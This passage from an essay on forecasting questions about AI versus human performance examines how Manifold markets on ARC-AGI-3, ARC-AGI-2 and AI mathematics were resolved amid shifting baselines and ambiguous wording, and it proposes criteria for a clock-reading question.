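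Even a released model can differ from the version its developer tested. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. But OpenAI ran that test without its product safeguards, and the launched version refuses to create such attacks. Clock reading is unlikely to trigger a refusal, but testers should still use the version that customers get.

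If the clock question requires a published test of a publicly available product, it may resolve Yes some months after a laboratory first had a system that good. But anyone could check the result, and forecasters wouldn't have to guess what companies had built in private.

The part of the clock question's criteria that deals with AI systems could then read:

> "An AI" means a system that its developer offers to the public for general use on the day of the test, free or paid. This excludes products sold mainly for reading clocks or other dials, and general models that anyone has trained further mainly for that purpose. A general model still qualifies if its ordinary training data included clock pictures. The test photographs and their recorded times must stay unpublished until the test is over. The system may use any general-purpose software that its developer offers to all customers, and it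 may write its own tools during the test. Nobody may give it clock-reading tools or more instructions than people receive. It may not use the internet or find out whether its answers are correct, and it gives one final answer per photograph. People must be able to enlarge the photographs. Testers must be independent of the developer, choose one version and one group of settings for each system before the test, and publish the results for every system they test. The date of a Yes is the day the testers publish the result.

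## How markets settled, or failed to settle, disputed wording

The clauses so far cover the people, the timing and the AI systems. The resolver still has to make a judgement if something happens that the criteria don't clearly cover, or if a benchmark's makers change the scores that a question relies on.

One position is that the resolver should apply the criteria as written, whatever the author intended, because traders can read the criteria before they bet and check the ruling against them afterwards. The opposing position is that the resolver should follow the author's purpose, because a question is useful only if readers learn what they wanted to know from its answer. But traders can't look up the author's purpose, and an author who holds shares in the market may be tempted to misstate it to suit their bet.

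Resolving a market by the letter of its rules can surprise people who read only the title. Manifold's *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set* concerned ARC-AGI-1, and its rules limited running costs to roughly $10,000. Late in 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored as high as 88% on that benchmark using a large amount of computing power. The option for 1 January 2025 still resolved No, presumably because the run exceeded the cost limit.

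Four other Manifold markets about AI and human performance were harder to settle.

### A score of 99.9% against a bar of 100%

Manifold's *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?* resolves Yes if the benchmark's creators find that a model has scored "at or above the human baseline" in 2026. The earliest commenter asked what the human score is, and traders gave different answers. One pointed out that ARC Prize's technical report defines the human baseline as 100%. He considered this binding, though he stressed that it didn't represent an average human. Another thought the market should ideally work like ARC-AGI-2, where the average person scored about 60%.

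The Decoder reported that the baseline at that time was the second-best of ten first-time players. A trader who tried one of the games finished its eight levels in 469 actions, compared with a baseline total of 577. He scored only 76.6% because he took more actions than the baseline on a couple of levels.

After ARC Prize switched to the median finisher in April 2026, a trader sold 770 play-money points' worth of No shares because the rules had changed, although he still thought No was likely. He also believed that an AI could now score up to 115%. This was a mistake, because 115% is the limit for one level, and ARC Prize states in its scoring documentation that the total runs from 0% to 100%. If totals above 100% were possible, an AI could make up for a poor game with several very good ones. As it is, a single game below 100% is enough to miss the bar. (It also means that no AI can score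 "above" the baseline, as the market's title requires.)

On 1 May the market was at 16%. In September, ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in its Standard harness and 99.9% in its Provider Adapter harness.

The 99.9% is closer to the bar than it may look. The total is the average of 55 games, so a shortfall of 0.1 percentage points equals losing about 5.5 points on one game and none on the rest. Astra must have finished every game in that run, unless the hidden games are far longer than the public ones, which have six to ten levels. Failing the last level of a ten-level game caps that game's score at 81.8%, which alone would lower the total to 99.7%.

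ARC Prize also wrote that Astra "matched and surpassed human parity" by the benchmark's measure of action efficiency, based on a different run, which scored 98.6%. OpenAI quotes a similar statement in its launch announcement, that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity".

| Reading of the human baseline | Astra's result | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Total of 100% in the Standard harness | 62.7% | No |
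| Total of 100% in either harness | 99.9% | No |
| Finishing every game, as at least two people did | Finished all 55, judging by the 99.9% | Yes |
| The creators' own statement on action efficiency | "matched and surpassed human parity" | Yes |
| The average tester's score | 62.7% or 99.9%, against about 48% | Yes |

The 48% in the last row is an estimate for the public games, taken from OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, so that comparison is approximate.

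The change of baseline, which made one trader sell, doesn't affect the answer. The old baseline was at least as hard as the new one on every level, and the old rules capped each level's score lower. The same moves would therefore have scored 99.9% or less under the old rules, so the question would still resolve No under the two readings that require a total of 100%.

The literal wording seems to favour No slightly, since the criteria refer to what a model "scores" and the only official score puts the human baseline at 100%. But the criteria also leave the evaluation to the benchmark's creators, who wrote in their summary that Astra surpassed the human baseline in action efficiency. The criteria don't name a harness either, and ARC Prize treats its two harnesses as measuring different things. The question's purpose favours Yes much more clearly, because Astra finished games that most people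 failed to finish, and in the run that ARC Prize analysed it used about half as many actions as the median finisher.

It is unclear whether the market's author has ruled on the September results. The market closes on 31 December 2026, so another model could still score 100% and remove most of the problem. If none does, a forecaster who said 16% will get a Brier score of 0.03 if the author rules No and 0.71 if the author rules Yes, even though the AI's performance is the same.

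### A leaderboard whose scores changed meaning

The April change also affected the Manifold market on when a model would first reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3. Although that market doesn't mention people, it relies only on ARC Prize's verified leaderboard, where every score is calculated from the human baseline.

The author was "pretty annoyed". The market's wording tied it to the public leaderboard, but people had traded when a score of 50% meant something else. The author wanted to keep the original scoring rules and add a note, but ARC Prize doesn't publish its results on the hidden games, so no outsider could calculate what a model would have scored under those rules. The author therefore adopted the new, more generous rules.

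In mid-June, traders saw a 15% chance of a 50% score before July and a 52% chance of one before the end of the year. Astra passed 50% in both harnesses in September.

Under the old rules, Astra's Standard score might not have been enough. If the second-best player on each level needed 11% fewer actions than the median player, a score of 62.7% could fall to about 50%, and a larger difference could take it below 50%. The Provider Adapter score was probably safe. In the run behind the parity claim, Astra used on average slightly under half as many actions as the median player. It would have scored below 50% on a typical level under the old rules only if the second-best player needed just a third or so as many actions as the median player. So the author's decision mattered if only the Standard harness counted, and probably not otherwise.

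A note on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* also limits it to systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, which would exclude all of Astra's runs. But ARC Prize's Astra report refers readers to the leaderboard for the full results, so it makes more sense to treat the note as out of date.

Other questions specify in advance how to handle changes. Manifold's *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?* keeps its bar at 85% even if the organizers change the requirements for the prize. This clause protects traders from a new threshold but doesn't name the set of puzzles, and the 2025 contest used the much harder ARC-AGI-2. Manifold's *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2027?* instead follows the prize if the test or the threshold changes.

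A market that follows the prize is easy to resolve, because the organizers announce whether someone has won. But traders then have to predict the organizers' decisions as well as progress in AI. A market that keeps the original standard avoids this problem, but it works only if somebody continues to measure AI systems against that standard. Nobody outside ARC Prize could do this for ARC-AGI-3.

A question's rules can cover some changes in a single sentence. Good Judgment Open's *What will be the level of accuracy achieved* was about the winning score in ARC Prize's 2025 contest. Its rules excluded the score of any disqualified entry and moved the closing date if the organizers postponed the deadline. The question closed with an answer of at least 20% but less than 30%.

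Even a market's author can be unsure of its purpose. Manifold's related market *Which lab will be the first to reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* uses the same leaderboard. Its author had seen Claude Opus 4.6 score about 80% on the public games with a fairly simple harness. He thought that if such results counted, the market would be about which lab first submitted a harness for verification. He said that, in spirit, the question was about a relatively plain language model, but conceded that he had argued against this interpretation on a similar market.

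Traders mostly wanted to rely on the leaderboard. One doubted that anyone could define the excluded software objectively, and another suggested that an explicit ban on outside harnesses might be simpler. The author asked for suggestions and put off the decision. Given Astra's results, that decision no longer matters, because OpenAI's model passed 50% even in the Standard harness, which gives the model little more than its own notes.

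### A human level taken from a news report

Manifold's *Will the ARC Prize Foundation succeed at making a new benchmark* asks whether ARC Prize can make a test that is easy for people and still hard for the best AI. It resolves Yes if ARC Prize announces a new benchmark before the end of 2025 and the best AI result in the following three months is less than half the human-level target.

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025, the market's author knew that at least two people had solved each puzzle, but didn't know the average human score. He then found an average of 60% in a TechCrunch article and told traders the same day that an AI would need to reach 30%. By April, the price of Yes was 82%.

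The 60% figure is only one of several defensible figures for human performance on ARC-AGI-2, as discussed under the first view. The highest, 100%, would have put the AI's threshold at 50%. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* proposes 53%, which would have put it at 26.5%. Even the 48% that results from assuming ten people per puzzle would have put it at 24%.

None of these would have changed the answer. According to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, o3 was at 3.0% around the beginning of May. An AI would have had to reach 24% before the three months ended on 24 June. ARC Prize lists the winner of its 2025 contest, which finished in November, at 24.0%.

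The author and the traders discussed the human average at some length, but the choice of window made far more difference to the answer. Whichever human figure the author picks, the answer is Yes with a three-month window and No with a window to the end of 2025. By the end of that year, the best system had reached 54%, which is more than half of even the highest human figure, 100%.

The rule of one half also made the market less sensitive to smaller problems. A trader reported that ARC Prize had already corrected eight of the 120 public puzzles. If the hidden set had contained as many mistakes, fixing them could have moved the human average by at most about seven percentage points, and the AI's threshold by three or four.

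The criteria omit the title's condition that the benchmark be "easy for humans". If people averaged 10% on some new benchmark and the best AI scored 4%, the market would resolve Yes. This didn't matter for ARC-AGI-2, although some readers may doubt that a test on which people average 60% is easy. Requiring a minimum human score would have fixed the problem.

A question's author can also put the number in the rules from the start. Manifold's *Google DeepMind announces a model that outperforms humans on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* defines outperforming humans as a verified score above 60% before 15 January 2026. Gemini 3 Deep Think's 84.6% came in February, about a month too late. Traders who thought the human figure should be 53% or 100% could disagree with the title but would have little basis for disputing the ruling.

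### A market that might resolve to 25%

Daniel Reeves used himself as the human baseline, rather than a published one, in Manifold's *Does AI Pareto-dominate technical but non-mathematician humans at math?*. AI wins if it can solve every maths problem that he can. Reeves has a degree in maths and computer science and a doctorate in algorithmic game theory, but says he is "emphatically not a mathematician". Anyone could submit problems until 10 January 2026, and the market would resolve No if Reeves could solve at least one that the leading models could not.

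Reeves wrote the rules carefully and didn't bet. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had one model in the comparison, and only one of the three had to succeed. The models could write and run code. Trick questions didn't count. Reeves could take hints and even use AI, as long as he meaningfully contributed and believed he would have found the answer alone in about two days.

The market's title was originally about whether AI had "surpassed" such people, which many readers would take to mean doing better overall. "Pareto-dominate" is closer to the criteria because it means being at least as good on every problem. A single failure is enough to resolve the market against AI, as with the Benx markets on tasks that most humans can solve.

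Isaac King, a trader, asked what would happen if a model solved a problem only 10% of the time. Reeves first suggested that a model should succeed in more than half of fresh sessions. He then proposed taking the problem that was hardest for AI among those he could reliably solve, and resolving the market to the percentage of the time that the best model solved it. On Manifold, a market that resolves to 25% pays a quarter of the full amount for each Yes share and three-quarters for each No share.

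A percentage avoids a jump from No to Yes when a model's success rate goes from 49% to 51%. But another trader pointed out that people don't have fresh sessions. Once Reeves has solved a problem, he can't forget it and try again, so nobody can measure his reliability in the same way.

One problem turned out to be hard to judge. In each step, a string of digits is cut into pieces at any points and replaced by the sum of the pieces, so 124 can become 12 + 4 = 16. The task is to show that three steps are always enough to reach a single digit, however long the string is. Adding every digit separately can take four steps, as when a string of 199 ones becomes 199, then 19, then 10, then 1. Keeping one pair of ones together takes only three, because the first sum is then 11 + 197 = 208, which becomes 10 and then 1.

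Reeves produced a proof based on the idea that joining two neighbouring digits raises the sum by nine times the first digit, so a solver can steer the first sum towards a number whose digits are almost all zeros. He had got stuck and reached the proof only after long discussions with GPT-5.2, and he felt that the real ideas had come from the AI.

GPT-5.2 hadn't clearly solved the problem alone either. The trader who submitted the problem checked a proof GPT-5.2 had written without help and found that its main claim was false. The proof seemed to assume that one step can always reach a two-digit number, but a string of 102 ones can't be reduced below 102 in one step. Reeves thought GPT-5.2 might still succeed with prompts like "keep going", which contain no mathematical help.

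On 23 January he suggested resolving to 25%. He multiplied a 50% chance that he had meaningfully contributed by a 50% chance that he could have solved the problem alone in two days.

A trader replied that the answer should be 75%. Under the criteria, Reeves has to meet both conditions for a human win, and a human win means No. If the conditions are independent, the chance of a human win is 25%, which leaves 75% for Yes. Reeves's figure would be right if either condition were enough, because the chance of meeting at least one is 75%.

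The trader is right about the wording, but the conditions probably aren't independent. Someone who could have solved the problem alone is more likely to have contributed to the joint proof. If the two conditions were always met together, the chance of meeting both would be 50%, so the market should resolve to between 50% and 75%. Any chance that GPT-5.2 had solved the problem unaided would raise that figure. Given Reeves's own estimates, no reading that requires both conditions can lead to 25%.

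The market was still unresolved on 7 February, with a price of 28%, close to the percentage Reeves had suggested and far from the one his criteria imply. Traders seem to have been forecasting his decision, which is sensible if they want to make a profit, but other readers can learn little about AI and mathematics from the price.

### Pricing an undecided meaning

Traders can allow for a disputed meaning. Suppose the criteria have several possible readings. Let $w_r$ be the chance that the resolver adopts reading $r$, and $p_r$ the chance of Yes under that reading. The overall chance of Yes is

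$$P(\text{Yes}) = \sum_r w_r\,p_r$$

For example, an AI might have a 90% chance of beating the average person on some benchmark by the closing date, and a 25% chance of reaching 100%. If the resolver is equally likely to adopt either bar, the chance of Yes is

$$0.5 \times 0.90 + 0.5 \times 0.25 = 57.5\%$$

The traders behind the 57.5% price are fairly confident that AI will beat the average person, though a reader might take the price to mean that experts are unsure.

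In this example, a hint from the resolver should move the price more than most news about AI. The price should rise by 32.5 percentage points if the resolver announces that the average person is the bar, but by only five points if a new model raises the chance of a perfect score from 25% to 35%. Traders therefore have good reason to spend their time questioning the author instead of studying AI.

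We also can't infer from the price how traders interpreted the wording. The 16% on the ARC-AGI-3 market in May could have come from traders who were certain that the bar was 100% and gave an AI a 16% chance of reaching it, or from traders who thought an AI had a 5% chance of a perfect score and a 60% chance of meeting a more lenient bar, and who saw a 20% chance that the resolver would choose the lenient one.

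The formula changes if the resolver may annul the question. Traders then get their stakes back, so a bet pays off only in the cases that the resolver decides. Suppose the resolver annuls the question whenever the two readings give different answers. An AI that reaches 100% also beats the average person, so the readings agree on Yes with probability 25%. They agree on No with probability 10%, when the AI fails to beat even the average person. The price should therefore be

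$$\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.10} \approx 71\%$$

The price is higher because it leaves out the 65% of cases in which the AI ends up between the two bars and the question never gets an answer, not because AI has become more capable.

### How often questions are annulled

Bosse and colleagues estimate an annulment rate of about 4% for their machine-written questions, compared with about 8% for Metaculus. Their estimate comes from only 100 questions, so its 95% interval runs from about 2% to 10%, which isn't enough to show that the machine-written questions are better.

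Neither figure is specific to AI questions, and both could understate how often wording causes trouble. None of the four markets had clearly been annulled, but in each the author had to interpret or add to the criteria after trading began. A count of annulled questions also leaves out disputes that end in a debatable Yes or No.

People who use prediction markets disagree about how much harm a rate of around 5% does. Some think it is tolerable because traders can offer slightly worse prices to allow for the risk, and odd rulings will help someone who bets on hundreds of questions about as often as they hurt.

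Others reply that disputes interfere with the trading that keeps prices consistent. If Yes is at 70% in one market and 80% in another on the same event, a trader can buy Yes in the first for 70 cents and No in the second for 20. If both markets resolve the same way, one share pays a dollar and the trader makes 10 cents. But if the first resolves No and the second Yes, the trader loses all 90 cents. A one-in-ten chance of this is enough to cancel the expected profit, unless the opposite split, where both shares pay, is also possible. If one market is annulled, the trader gets that stake back and is left with an ordinary bet on the other.

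Critics also argue that disputes are most common on controversial events, where people most need a price they can trust. This seems the stronger objection for questions about the average human. Criteria that don't specify whether the threshold is an average human score or 100% cause no trouble while AI scores 3%, or once it scores 100%. They fail when AI scores between those two thresholds, which is when readers most want to know whether it has caught up with people. Even if the effects of odd rulings cancel out across a trader's bets, someone who wants to learn how AI is progressing still lacks the answers.

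Annulment is the right choice when the evidence doesn't exist, for example if nobody tested enough people. It is a poor way to handle disputed wording, because the resolver usually knows what happened and only has to choose a reading. Resolving to a percentage also divides the money without answering the question.

Resolvers should therefore follow a question's literal wording whenever it gives one answer, even an awkward one, because traders relied on it. If the wording allows several readings, the question's purpose can help resolvers choose between them, provided the author states that purpose before anyone bets. A changed baseline is easier to handle for the clock question than it was for ARC-AGI-3, because testers can publish everyone's answers once the test is over.

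The part of the clock question's criteria that deals with changes and disputes could then read:

> The question names its resolver, who may not bet or forecast on it. The resolver applies the criteria as they stood when forecasting opened, and these take priority over the title. After the test, testers must publish the photographs, the recorded times, and every answer from each person and AI system. If testers later correct a recorded time, or change their scoring or the group of people they count, the resolver recalculates the human and AI scores under these criteria. If the resolver cannot do this, the study does not count. If the wording allows more than one reading, the resolver publishes the answer under each and gives forecasters 14 days to comment. If the answers differ, the resolver chooses the reading that best fits the question's purpose, which is to find out whether an AI that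 anyone can use reads ordinary clocks more accurately than a typical adult. The resolver must then answer Yes or No, not a percentage, and may annul the question only for lack of evidence.
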